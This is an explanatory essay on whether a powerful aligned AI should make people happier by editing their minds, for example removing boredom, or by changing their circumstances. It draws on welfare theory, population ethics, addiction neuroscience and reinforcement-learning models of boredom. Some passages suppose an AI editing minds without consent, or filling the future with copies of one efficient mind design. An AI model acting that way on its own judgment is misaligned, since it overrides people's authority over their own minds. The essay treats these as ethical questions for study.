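# Should an Aligned AI Change Human Minds or Change the World? Boredom, Pleasure and Population Ethics

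## What is being asked, and the terms needed to follow it

A powerful AI that serves human good could make people happier by changing their circumstances or by changing their minds. Suppose someone has lived comfortably under its care for three hundred years and has grown bored. The AI could keep finding them new things to do, such as learning instruments, meeting strangers or exploring a new branch of mathematics. Or it could alter their brain so that they no longer get bored, and a song pleases them as much on the ten-thousandth hearing as on the first. Either option would end the person's complaints. Whether the two outcomes are equally good for the person, and whether the AI may alter the brain if that takes fewer resources, are mostly ethical questions. They involve AI because an AI might one day have the power to choose.

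The first route is *changing the world*, in which the AI alters a person's circumstances to better serve the feelings and wants the person already has. The second is *changing minds*, in which the AI alters what a person feels, wants or tires of and leaves the circumstances as they are. The distinction is a little blurred, since a good music teacher also changes what a pupil enjoys. But the teacher does this through lessons and practice, which the pupil can question or quit, while an edit to the brain skips that process.

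### Three edits that are easy to confuse

Boredom is the unpleasant feeling that what one is doing no longer offers anything worth attention. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) describes it as a signal that a person has strayed from an optimal zone of mental engagement. Removing boredom means switching that signal off or making it no longer unpleasant. For the song to satisfy for ever, the pleasure must also not fade, because someone who lost only the tedium might sit contentedly through a song they no longer enjoyed. In a milder version, people can still get bored but directly control when they do. Changing the world instead would mean supplying new and interesting things to do.

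Another edit would weaken the pull of cheap pleasures, which are easy to produce and bring no learning, achievement or relationship, such as those of a slot machine or an endless feed of short videos. A person who sits down to practise the cello would then not drift back to the feed, though they might still enjoy it if they looked at it. Changing the world instead would mean making the feed harder to reach or more expensive, as laws do with tobacco and gambling, or making cello lessons easier to get. This edit and the removal of boredom can work against each other, because a person who never gets bored can stay with a cheap pleasure indefinitely, while one who feels no pull towards it will hardly start.

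The most drastic edit removes hedonic experience, meaning all experience that feels good or bad to the one who has it. An agent without it might still perceive, reason and pursue goals, but nothing would hurt or please it. An AI could make this edit to living people or build future agents without hedonic experience. The closest change to the world is to remove the causes of suffering (disease, cruelty, bereavement) while leaving people able to suffer. This matches only half of the edit, because the edit also removes pleasure, and no improvement in anyone's circumstances corresponds to that.

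All three differ from *wireheading*, which is producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system, without the events that normally cause it. LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, a page on how to design an enjoyable future, uses the word for people who stimulate the relevant parts of their brains, feel bliss for eternity and pursue no other experience. Wireheading gives a person a new source of pleasure, whereas removing boredom only keeps them from tiring of the sources they already have.

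### What "better for a person" means

The usual standard for comparing the two routes is *welfare*, or well-being, which means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of value. For example, a gift to charity may be morally good and good for the people who receive the money, but it may or may not be good for the giver. Welfare can also be assessed at a moment or over a whole life. The difference matters for edits to a mind, because an edit made to relieve an afternoon's boredom may last for the rest of the person's life.

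Philosophers commonly sort theories of welfare into three families, a division that Derek Parfit set out in 1984.

*Hedonism* is the theory that welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of suffering. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, a pleasure's value depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. Suppose an unborn soul can choose between a rich human life of eighty years and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels one faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's view, the oyster's life is the better choice if it is long enough. John Stuart Mill wanted to avoid that result, so he also counted the quality of pleasures, holding that some are by nature more valuable than others. Mill's "lower" pleasures are not quite the same as easily obtained ones. An electrode that delivered the exact delight of reading Shakespeare, without the reading, would supply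 an easily obtained pleasure, however refined it felt.

*Desire theory* is the view that welfare consists of getting what one wants. Robert Nozick's experience machine shows how it differs from hedonism. A woman wants to write a great novel, and the machine feeds her brain a flawless illusion that she is writing one. She never finds out. Her pleasure is real, so a hedonist counts it in full. A desire theorist thinks her life goes worse because her desire to write a novel is unfulfilled, even though she feels no disappointment.

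Desire theorists disagree about which desires count. Some look only at what a person wants now, while others look at the whole life. Others ask what the person would want with full information, because people can choose without understanding their options. For example, a young man who has lived in a monastery since early childhood might choose to stay on as a monk rather than work outside as a cook or a gardener, with no idea what those other two lives are like. Desire theorists also disagree about what a desire is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can have welfare of their own, reports the philosopher Chris Heathwood's view that only genuine attraction to a thing contributes to welfare, and a mere disposition to pursue it does not. Someone who keeps scrolling without liking what they see may have only the disposition.

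*Objective list theory* is the theory that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. In a case John Rawls made famous, a brilliant Harvard mathematician knows all her options and wants above everything to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. If she gets to do it, a desire theorist may have to say that her life is going very well. An objective list theorist can say that her life is worse for lacking friendship and discovery, even though she would not care about either. The list may also include autonomy, which means living by one's own informed choices.

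When the listener hears the song for the ten-thousandth time, a hedonist asks how pleasant the experience is. A desire theorist asks whether the listener wants it, and must then decide whether to count the listener's desires from before the edit or after it. An objective list theorist asks what else the listener's life contains. If pleasure is just an experience that one wants to continue, as some philosophers hold, then a listener who wants the song to go on is therefore enjoying it, and hedonism and desire theory become hard to tell apart.

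### What an AI is told to promote

No theory of welfare implies that anyone should act in a particular way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still forbid all interference with people who live otherwise. To act on a theory, an AI needs a *value specification*, a statement of what it should promote. People can write the specification, or the AI can learn it from them.

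Developers of present systems do both. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which of a model's answers are better, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In constitutional methods, developers write a charter of principles, and the model uses it to criticise and revise its own answers. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that having a system learn values doesn't avoid the need to choose them, because someone still has to decide whose behaviour it learns from and whether to leave out people who behave badly.

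Specifications also differ in what they tell the AI to promote. A *welfare-based* specification directs the AI to make lives go well for those who live them, according to some theory of what that involves. A *preference-based* one directs it to bring about what people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of the preference-based approach, describes its standard form, in which an AI that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and an AI that serves many should do the same for their preferences in aggregate. Gabriel frames the difference as whether the agent should do what I intend or what is good for me.

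*Position* (2024), a review of research on alignment between humans and AI, draws on Gabriel to distinguish two senses of "preference". *Revealed preferences* are those that a person's behaviour shows. *Informed preferences* are what the person would want if rational and well informed. The two often differ. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect what they value. Laukkonen and colleagues add that people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding.

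Suppose the bored person says, "Find me something to do, and leave my brain alone." An AI with a preference-based specification starts from that request and departs from it only if it judges that the person would say something else if better informed. An AI with a welfare-based specification treats the request as evidence, possibly strong evidence, of what would make the person's life go well. How much the refusal matters depends on the specification's theory of welfare. If that theory is hedonism, the refusal matters only to the extent that being overruled would distress the person. It matters a good deal more if the theory includes autonomy among the things that make a life go well.

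The two kinds of specification overlap under a desire theory of welfare, which holds that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. "Make this life go well" then means nearly the same as "give this person what they want". The two can still differ, for example when someone wants a distant forest to survive for centuries after their death. Saving the forest satisfies the preference, but many people would hesitate to say that it makes the person's life go better.

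Neither kind of specification has to be simply an instruction to maximise. Gabriel discusses *satisficing*, which requires only that people have enough of certain goods, and rights that limit what an agent may do in pursuit of a goal. A rule such as "never alter a mind without its owner's consent" could be part of either kind, though Gabriel warns that it may be hard to guarantee that systems that learn mainly by optimising will respect rights.

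### When the AI also decides who exists

Everything so far concerns a person who already exists. An AI that understood minds well enough to remove boredom from one could probably also build new minds, and copy them if minds can run on computers. It could then avoid the problem of consent by leaving the bored person as they are and creating a million people who never get bored. This would alter nobody and override no one's wishes about their own mind, since the new people had no wishes before they existed.

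Whether that would be an improvement is a question for population ethics, because the outcomes being compared contain different people. Theories of welfare don't settle it, since they cover only how well each life goes. A *population axiology* is a theory that ranks outcomes in which different numbers or kinds of beings exist. The simplest is the *total view*, on which the outcome with the larger sum of welfare is better. Suppose the same resources could support either 1,000 people of the present kind with a welfare of 10 each, or 3,000 easily contented minds with a welfare of 5 each. The sums are 10,000 and 15,000, so the total view ranks the second outcome higher, although everyone in it has half the welfare of anyone in the first.

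The design of a mind therefore affects both how well that mind's life goes and how many such lives the available resources can support. An agent that found one especially efficient design would have a reason to repeat it. Taken far enough, that repetition would produce a *monoculture*, a future made up almost wholly of copies of one kind of life or experience. Preference-based specifications face an added difficulty because they refer to what people want, and the AI is now choosing which people will exist and therefore what they will want.

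### Where the question comes from

The fear that a perfected future would be dull is much older than this debate, and it is a common objection to extending human life. Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed it at length on LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and AI, in the Fun Theory Sequence, which he completed in January 2009. More recently, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what problem people would face once they had solved all the others. His book on the subject, *Deep Utopia*, is reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*.

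The question took its present form on LessWrong in May 2021. On the 14th, a user named Jozdien posted *Utopic Nightmares*, which considers the idea that a civilisation with little left to gain from further progress might edit out boredom. A reply, *Against Against Boredom*, presented a small mathematical model of an agent for which boredom is useful. AI is not central to the original post, but in the comments Jozdien suggests that artificial general intelligence could handle any remaining problems so that people wouldn't have to.

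The exchange draws on Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). In Huxley's World State, technicians grow embryos in bottles and can split a single egg into as many as ninety-six identical people. Recorded lessons played to sleeping children teach each caste to like its place, and a drug called soma relieves any remaining unhappiness. The rulers shape both the world and its inhabitants to fit each other, and decide how many of each sort to make. Most readers are appalled, even though nearly everyone in the book is content. During a heated argument about the novel, Jozdien thought that a society that perfected everyone's genes and upbringing might end up with identical people, and admits to having felt some horror at the idea.

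## How boredom and pleasure steer a mind

People tend to return to whatever gave them pleasure, and boredom drives them away from what they are doing. Editing either feeling would therefore change behaviour as well as experience.

### Why pleasures fade

*Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency for good things to give less pleasure as they become familiar. *Subjective functions* (2025), a paper on agents that choose their own goals, cites some of the evidence. In a 1978 study, lottery winners were in general no happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. In a 1981 study, people who repeatedly ate the same food found it less pleasant and then ate less of it. The effects of bad events fade too. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) cites research on accident victims and on people going through divorce or paralysis, most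 of whom eventually returned to roughly their earlier level of happiness. Psychologists call this the *hedonic treadmill*.

Adaptation also shows in behaviour. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* points out that animals and people generally respond less to a stimulus the more often they meet it, and argues that this applies to rewards as well. A reward by definition strengthens the behaviour that produces it, but if its effect fades with repetition, more rewards may not mean more of the behaviour.

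One explanation is that happiness depends on how an outcome compares with what the person expected. Daswani and Leike define it that way for agents that learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In their definition,

happiness = r + γ × V(new) − V(old)

where r is the reward the agent has just received and V is its estimate of all the reward still to come, before and after the event. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a listener gets a reward of 2 from every hearing of a song, and γ is 0.9. Once the listener knows what to expect, V settles at 20, and each hearing produces 2 + 18 − 20 = 0. If an AI doubled the reward to 4, the next hearing would produce 4 + 18 − 20 = 2. But V would then climb to 40, and happiness would return to zero. Daswani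 and Leike prove the general result that an agent with complete knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero.

They tested the formula on data from 18,420 people who played a gambling game on their phones and rated their happiness every two or three rounds. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings. A simple running total of winnings did about as well, at 0.59, so the data couldn't distinguish between the two ideas. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, later used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Happiness followed people's surprise at whether an option paid off, which helped them learn, and did not follow the size of the payment. This result favours the expectation account, at least for moment-to-moment mood in a game, but is much weaker evidence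 about people's satisfaction with their lives.

Daswani and Leike distinguish pleasure, which they identify with reward, from happiness. An edit meant to make a song satisfy for ever could keep the pleasure of each hearing constant and still leave the listener no happier than before, unless it also stopped their expectations from rising to match.

### Wanting and liking

People can also be drawn to things they no longer enjoy. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge use "wanting" for the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, and "liking" for the pleasure of having it. They review three decades of evidence in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024).

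The distinction came out of experiments whose results Robinson and Berridge did not expect. In the 1980s they thought, like most researchers, that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge measured pleasure in rats by their facial expressions, since rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Some of the rats had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. They never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without making them like it more. Parkinson's disease also depletes dopamine, and patients who had become apathetic about rewards still gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes.

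Robinson and Berridge use this to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive to drugs and to anything associated with them. The craving grows while the pleasure stays the same or declines, and the change can last for years after the person quits. People can also want something without noticing that they want it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often.

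Not everyone in the field accepts the separation between wanting and liking. Robinson and Berridge quote prominent addiction researchers who still attribute a loss of drug pleasure to reduced dopamine. But the findings from the rats and the Parkinson's patients are hard to explain if dopamine is the main source of enjoyment. Liking seems to depend on a fragile network of "hedonic hotspots", which *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes as tiny areas of brain tissue that can amplify pleasure. The paper describes the system behind wanting as large and robust.

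An AI that edits minds would need to distinguish liking from wanting. To keep a song delightful on its ten-thousandth hearing, it would have to preserve the listener's liking. Reducing wanting could weaken someone's urge to keep watching an endless video feed, and might leave their enjoyment of the videos intact. An AI that confused the two could produce people who play the song compulsively without enjoying it.

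### What boredom responds to

Danckert and Elpidorou describe boredom as a signal of poor mental engagement, which makes it a feeling about how well a person is using their attention, and not just an absence of pleasure. A task can fail to hold attention because it is too easy, like stuffing envelopes, or too hard, like following a lecture in a language one barely knows. In both cases, boredom pushes the person to turn their attention to something else, but doesn't specify what.

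This is also why boredom and hedonic adaptation can each occur without the other. A familiar song may no longer thrill someone but still hold their attention while they dance to it with friends. A waiting room can bore a person who never took any pleasure in it.

In 2014, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues published the best-known experiment on people with nothing to do. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Fifty-five undergraduates first tried several stimuli, including a mild electric shock, and 76 per cent said they would pay to avoid having the shock again. Each student then sat alone for fifteen minutes with instructions to entertain themselves with their own thoughts, and could press a button to receive the shock again. Twenty-five of them did (45 per cent), including 71 per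 cent of the men and 26 per cent of the women. Most of these pressed it once or twice, but one person pressed it 119 times and another 190 times.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that people found having to think entertaining thoughts so unpleasant that many preferred a shock. In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox and colleagues (2014) pointed out that 57 per cent of participants never shocked themselves and only 17 per cent did so more than twice. (These percentages apparently leave out the students who would not have paid to avoid the shock.) A shock lasts a second or two, so nearly everyone spent nearly all of the fifteen minutes just thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking. The data had surprised them, even in versions where participants had time to prepare and could choose their topics.

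Eder and colleagues then ran four experiments of their own with 254 people. In the first, 70 participants could press four buttons, which gave a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one or one of random strength. Of the 70, 62 shocked themselves, and the median participant took ten shocks. Most of those who shocked themselves tried every button, although someone who only wanted a distraction from thinking could have used just the weakest. On average, participants rated the fifteen minutes as slightly pleasant. In a later experiment, people kept shocking themselves even when they had help thinking of pleasant things. Eder and colleagues conclude that many participants were simply curious about the shocks.

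Boredom may still have contributed. In the first of these experiments, participants who reported more boredom also gave themselves more shocks, with a correlation of 0.31. But that doesn't establish whether boredom led to the shocks or the reverse, and in Wilson's original study, participants who shocked themselves were no more bored than those who didn't. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the popular claim that people will choose pain over boredom. The studies do show that people with nothing to do will try things they expect to dislike, and boredom is probably only one of the reasons. A person who never felt bored might still look for new experiences if the edit left their curiosity intact.

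### A model with a constant in it

Computer scientists call a similar problem *exploration and exploitation*. Exploitation means using the best option found so far, and exploration means trying options whose results are uncertain. An agent that explores too little may settle for a mediocre option, while one that explores too much wastes time on bad ones. Boredom looks like a natural push towards exploration. *In Praise of Boredom*, one of Yudkowsky's Fun Theory essays, grants that evolution may have produced boredom for such reasons but treats it as something humans now value for its own sake.

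*Against Against Boredom*, the reply to *Utopic Nightmares*, tries to capture what boredom does in a formula. Its imaginary agent estimates how many future states it could still reach from where it is, and acts to make that number as large as possible. Call the estimate V. What the agent feels at each step is the change in V plus a constant c:

reward = V(now) − V(before) + c

Suppose V goes 3, 5, 6, 6, 6. The agent improves its position twice and then gets stuck.

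| Step | c = 0 | c = +2 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 to 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 to 6 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 to 6 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 11 | −1 |

The stuck agent feels nothing when c is 0, steady bliss when c is +2, and steady suffering when c is −1. The post suggests that c is well below zero in humans, since people suffer when nothing changes, and that evolution favoured a negative value because it stops people from settling too early.

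The formula describes the feeling of being stuck quite well, but it doesn't explain why the feeling would get anyone unstuck, because the agent receives the constant c whatever it does. Suppose the agent at 6 knows of a detour through a worse position, so that V would go 6, 4, 8, 8. Over those three steps the detour earns −2 + 4 + 0 = 2, plus 3c, while staying put earns 0 plus 3c. If c is −1, the totals are −1 for the detour and −3 for staying. If c is +2, they are 8 and 6. The detour is better by 2 whatever c is, so an agent in constant bliss would take it just as readily as one in constant misery. This matters for David Pearce's proposal that people could live on "gradients of bliss".

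The same holds if the task never ends. Adding c to every reward adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every course of action. If γ is 0.9, each value rises by 20 when c is +2 and falls by 10 when c is −1. Since every value changes by the same amount, the best option stays the best. Daswani and Leike treat the original and shifted problems as two forms of the same problem.

The value of c can change the best choice when the agent can end the task. Suppose the agent can switch itself off, and that being off has a value of 0. With c at 0, staying at 6 for ever earns 0 and switching off earns −6, so it stays. With c at −1, staying for ever earns −10, while switching off earns −6 and a final −1, or −7 in total, so it switches off. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) gives the general rule that subtracting enough from every reward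 makes it best to finish as quickly as possible, while adding enough makes it best to drag the task out. The paper's remedy is to adjust the final reward for all the steps the agent would otherwise have gone through. In the example, switching off would then earn −6 − 10 = −16, and staying would again be better by 6.

A negative constant can affect whether an agent carries on, but not which activity it chooses. Boredom has to affect that choice, because a bored person is mostly looking for something else to do.

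One important qualification concerns agents that are still learning. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, put an agent in a maze where only the far corner gave a reward. Subtracting a constant from every reward made the agent learn much faster. Its estimates of each action's value began near zero, so the actions it tried soon looked worse than those it hadn't, and it switched to the untried ones. Adding a constant instead makes familiar actions look better than unfamiliar ones, so the agent sticks to what it knows. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) applies the same method to an agent that tunes another algorithm's settings, and explains its success in the same way.

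However, the effect comes from the agent's inaccurate starting estimates, so it fades as they improve. By the ten-thousandth time someone hears a song, they know exactly what it is like. Boredom should be strongest at that point, but a constant has the least effect then.

The post also compares the negative constant with *simulated annealing*, a method of searching for the best solution to a problem by occasionally accepting a worse one. A search that accepted only improvements would stop at a *local maximum*, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best available. Simulated annealing avoids this by accepting a drop of size d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. A drop of 2 has a 37 per cent chance of acceptance when T is 2 and about a 2 per cent chance when T is 0.5. The comparison holds in that temporary losses can lead to a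 better result, but adding a constant to every solution's score would not change the size of any drop or its chance of acceptance. The method also becomes less likely to accept a drop over time, whereas a person stuck with the same song becomes more restless.

### Tying the feeling to repetition

A rule that acts like boredom has to treat familiar and unfamiliar options differently. One simple version replaces the constant c with a novelty bonus of 2/n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in that state, counting the present visit. If V again goes 3, 5, 6, 6, 6, the rewards are 4, 3, 1 and about 0.67. The first two match those of the blissful agent with c at +2, but the reward then shrinks as the agent stays in the same state.

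Suppose the agent looks one step ahead and can move to a neighbouring state it has never visited, with a value of only 4.6. A fourth visit to the state worth 6 would earn 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, while moving would earn −1.4 + 2 = 0.6, so the agent moves to the worse state. An agent with c fixed at +2 would stay, because staying earns 2 and moving earns 0.6. An agent with c fixed at −1 would also stay, because staying earns −1 and moving earns −2.4. From the new state, the bored agent may find a route to something better than 6 that the other two will never find.

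Real systems use more elaborate versions of this idea. Sun and colleagues describe one called Random Network Distillation, in which a trainable neural network learns to imitate a fixed one on the situations the agent encounters. The bonus is the gap between the two networks' outputs, which shrinks towards zero in familiar situations and stays large in rare ones. Sun and colleagues also note a weakness of such methods, which is that the agent has to visit a new state before it can learn that the visit earns a bonus. This weakness doesn't appear in my two-line example because the agent there knows the bonus in advance.

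Counting visits isn't a complete account of boredom either. Under the 2/n rule, a song never becomes fresh again, but people often enjoy a song again after a year without it. And a screen of random static never shows the same picture twice, so a rule that counted pictures would make it endlessly interesting. A better rule would reward learning. Some curiosity-based methods do something like this by basing the agent's reward on how its prediction errors change over time. Static would then become boring, because nobody gets better at predicting it. This rule is also closer to the idea that boredom reflects a poor use of attention.

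### What dissatisfaction buys

If fading pleasure and unfavourable comparisons help an agent to learn, an agent without them should do measurably worse. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) tested this in simulated agents. The agents collected *objective* reward, which measured success at the task, but learned from a *subjective* reward that could include two further parts. The first, habituation, subtracted what the agent had come to expect from an action. The second, comparison, subtracted a fixed aspiration level, so that anything below it counted as a loss.

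In the main experiments an agent had to find food on a small grid with walls, poison and traps. The food either stayed in one place or moved every 1,250 steps. The table gives the average objective reward for the best-tuned agent of each kind. The agents with moving food lived twice as long, so the two columns are not comparable.

| What the agent learned from | Food stays put | Food moves |
|---|---|---|
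| Task reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Habituation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Habituation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped by making empty squares unpleasant. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 received a reward of −0.95 on each empty square, lowered its estimate of that square and moved to one it hadn't tried. An agent without comparison received 0 everywhere and wandered back and forth at random until it happened to find the food. A fixed aspiration is another constant, subtracted at every step, so its effect looks much like the one Sun and colleagues describe. But Dubey and colleagues report that optimistic starting estimates could not fully explain the benefit, so something else may contribute.

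Habituation mattered most when the food moved. In a simplified four-square version, the agent that learned only from the task came to value the food square at 100. When the food disappeared, that value fell so slowly that the agent was still waiting there fifty steps later. An agent with both habituation and comparison came to value the square at about 1, and it soon left when the food was gone. Habituation also corrected for excessive comparison. On a larger grid where finding food always sent the agent back to its starting point, an agent with comparison alone could learn to value that starting point so negatively that it began to avoid the food.

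If we assume that an agent's happiness is its subjective reward, the agents gave up some happiness for these gains. The agents that performed best were usually moderately unhappy. Those with very low aspirations were happy but did badly. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 received a subjective reward of +0.1 on every empty square, so it would probably never find the food. High aspirations made agents both miserable and unsuccessful. In a further test, the agents chose among ten options whose payoffs drifted continually. The best strategy was to raise the aspiration at every step, which earned 34,609, compared with 32,220 for an agent without comparison. But the successful agent's subjective reward kept falling as its objective reward grew.

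Dissatisfaction didn't always help. When the ten options were all good and nearly equal, agents with a fixed aspiration felt worse than agents without one but earned about the same (4,786 versus 4,792). This is perhaps the most relevant result for a world that an AI has already made very good, because a dissatisfied person there may have little left to find. Whether it applies depends on how much that world keeps changing, since the same kind of dissatisfaction did help when the food moved.

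These results come from simple simulated agents, and Dubey and colleagues warn against generalising them to real life. Their measure of happiness also doesn't clearly separate wanting from liking, and they leave boredom to future work. *Subjective functions* has since explored a related idea, in which agents choose goals partly by how much prediction error they expect from pursuing them. Reaching a goal uses up that error, so the agent loses interest and looks for another. In that model, an agent can be drawn to a new goal without the old one first making it miserable.

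Dubey and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they did not simulate, that a separate controller might let an agent stay dissatisfied while it still had something to gain and keep it happy once it had done well enough. This resembles the milder edit in which people decide for themselves when to be bored. The controller would need a way to determine what counts as well enough, and that standard would shift as the world changed.

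## The argument for editing boredom out

In the simulations that Dubey and colleagues ran, dissatisfaction stopped paying once all the options were good and nearly equal. If humanity ever reaches a similar point, boredom might cost people more than it brings them. Jozdien's argument in *Utopic Nightmares* depends on that possibility. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Boredom was useful in the environment humans evolved in, partly because it drove them to discover things.
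2. As people gain control over their surroundings, each further advance will improve their lives by less. Eventually the gains won't make up for the happiness that boredom costs.
3. People already manage their unpleasant feelings, for example by avoiding company that makes them miserable or angry.
4. Once the gains have shrunk that far, removing boredom, or giving people direct control over it, would therefore continue what they already do.

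Jozdien also assumes that the edit is possible, reasoning that a mind is a physical system of signals, subroutines and memories that advanced enough technology could rewrite.

The claim about shrinking gains can hold even if discovery continues. Suppose boredom lowers one person's welfare by 5 units a year. If the discoveries it prompts add 50 units a year across everyone, the boredom raises total welfare, but if they add only 2, it lowers it. The total has to include everyone who benefits, though, and one restless inventor can improve the lives of billions.

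Editing boredom out goes further than what people already do to avoid unpleasant feelings, which weakens the comparison between them. Someone who leaves a hateful online community has changed their circumstances but can still get angry when provoked. Taking medication for anxiety is a closer parallel, but it usually reduces the feeling for a while without making it impossible. People can want less of a feeling without wanting to lose it entirely. In *The Other Side of Happiness*, the psychologist Brock Bastian (2018) sees the same impulse to reduce pain in consumerism, religion, medicine and self-help, but adds that people rarely ask what complete success would mean.

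### Pearce's gradients of bliss

Jozdien's proposal resembles part of a much larger and older programme. In his online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the philosopher David Pearce (1995) argues that humanity should use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He expects boredom to become physically impossible within a few generations.

Pearce thinks that changing the world can't end boredom, because of the hedonic treadmill. He predicts that even if virtual reality gave everyone whatever surroundings and adventures they wanted, at almost no cost, people would come to expect this as their right, and boredom and anxiety would return. The evidence for the treadmill supports this only in part. It shows that people get used to particular gains, such as a lottery win, but not that they get used to a steady supply of new things to learn. Blain and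 Rutledge found that mood in their task depended on learning, so a world with plenty left to learn might keep people in good spirits without any change to their minds.

His alternative, which he calls *gradients of bliss*, is to raise the whole range of feeling while keeping differences within it. In a conversation with Ludwig Raal, *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (2025), Pearce represents the present human range as −10 to +10 and imagines replacing it with one from +70 to +100. If the old scale were stretched evenly onto the new one, a tedious hour now rated −4 would become 79, and a good cello lesson now rated +4 would become 91. The lesson would still feel better than the tedious hour, so the person would still have a reason to prefer it. Pearce argues that feelings guide behaviour through their differences, which don't have to extend below zero.

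This fits the earlier result that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best option the best. But the argument assumes that the person knows about the better option. Someone at 79 who has never heard of cello lessons might never look for them, like the contented agents in Dubey and colleagues' simulations. For a gradient to replace boredom, the pleasure of an activity would therefore have to fall with repetition. A favourite song might start at 97 and slip to 82 after enough hearings, and the listener would then look for something else without ever having been unhappy. This differs from an edit that makes the song satisfying for ever.

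It also differs from uniform bliss, in which everyone is permanently at the maximum. Pearce rejects uniform bliss, at least for the foreseeable future, mainly because it would discard the information that feelings carry. He adds that uniformly happy beings would have fewer descendants than others, and that a society that values creativity and change would accept gradients more readily. But he only conjectures that gradients will survive. If machines took over every function that dips in feeling now serve, the dips might become unnecessary, and he sees no guarantee that a rational superintelligence would tolerate them. A sufficiently capable AI would thus remove the main practical reason for preferring gradients to uniform bliss.

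Pearce tells Raal that the three methods are genes, drugs or electrodes (wireheading), and he prefers genes. An electrode could produce ecstasy that wasn't about anything, whereas a musician living on gradients of bliss would still be moved by music and still have friends and projects. Pearce thinks wireheading is a legitimate choice for people who want it, but that most people want to feel happy for good reasons.

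The preference for genes creates a difficulty about consent. Pearce says that nobody will have to be happy against their will, but someone whose parents chose their genes had no say. He replies that we wouldn't deliberately pass on a chronic pain syndrome so that our children could decide for themselves whether to keep it. This reply is strong for severe depression but less convincing for boredom, which most people don't consider an illness.

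### What the evidence shows

Pearce's most direct argument about boredom starts from *déjà vu*, in which a new situation feels familiar, and its rarer opposite, *jamais vu*, in which a familiar situation feels new. He argues that because things can feel new when they aren't, engineers could in principle attach that feeling to every moment of life, presumably including the ten-thousandth hearing of a song. The feeling of novelty can indeed occur without actual novelty, but these episodes are brief and usually disconcerting. A person who found everything new might have trouble telling what they had already done.

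Pearce also argues that pleasure doesn't have to fade. Rats that can stimulate their own brains' reward circuits do so for days, in preference to food, sleep and sex. In 1995 Pearce took this as confirmation that happiness never palls. Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking suggests that the rats may instead keep wanting the stimulation whether or not they enjoy it. Pearce now tells Raal that the brain's so-called pleasure centres are probably better described as desire centres. If that's right, the rat experiments show that wanting can persist but leave open whether pleasure can.

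His human examples are more relevant. In the early 1950s, tuberculosis patients at an American sanatorium for veterans took a drug called iproniazid, and after a few weeks many of them felt exceptionally happy. Pearce reports that most had not been depressed before and that the effect didn't wear off with continued use. The evidence is anecdotal and the patients were recovering from an illness, although he denies that their recovery explains their happiness. He also points to *hyperthymic* people, who are unusually happy by temperament without being manic, and suggests studying them to learn the benefits and pitfalls of such a life.

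Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, is the best-known case of a person who has lived with very little pain or anxiety. Researchers learned of her when she was 66, after she needed almost no pain relief following a hand operation that is normally painful. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) describe her case in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*. She had often cut or burned herself without feeling pain, and a badly damaged hip hadn't hurt her either. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She also had memory lapses, such as losing a word in the middle of a sentence.

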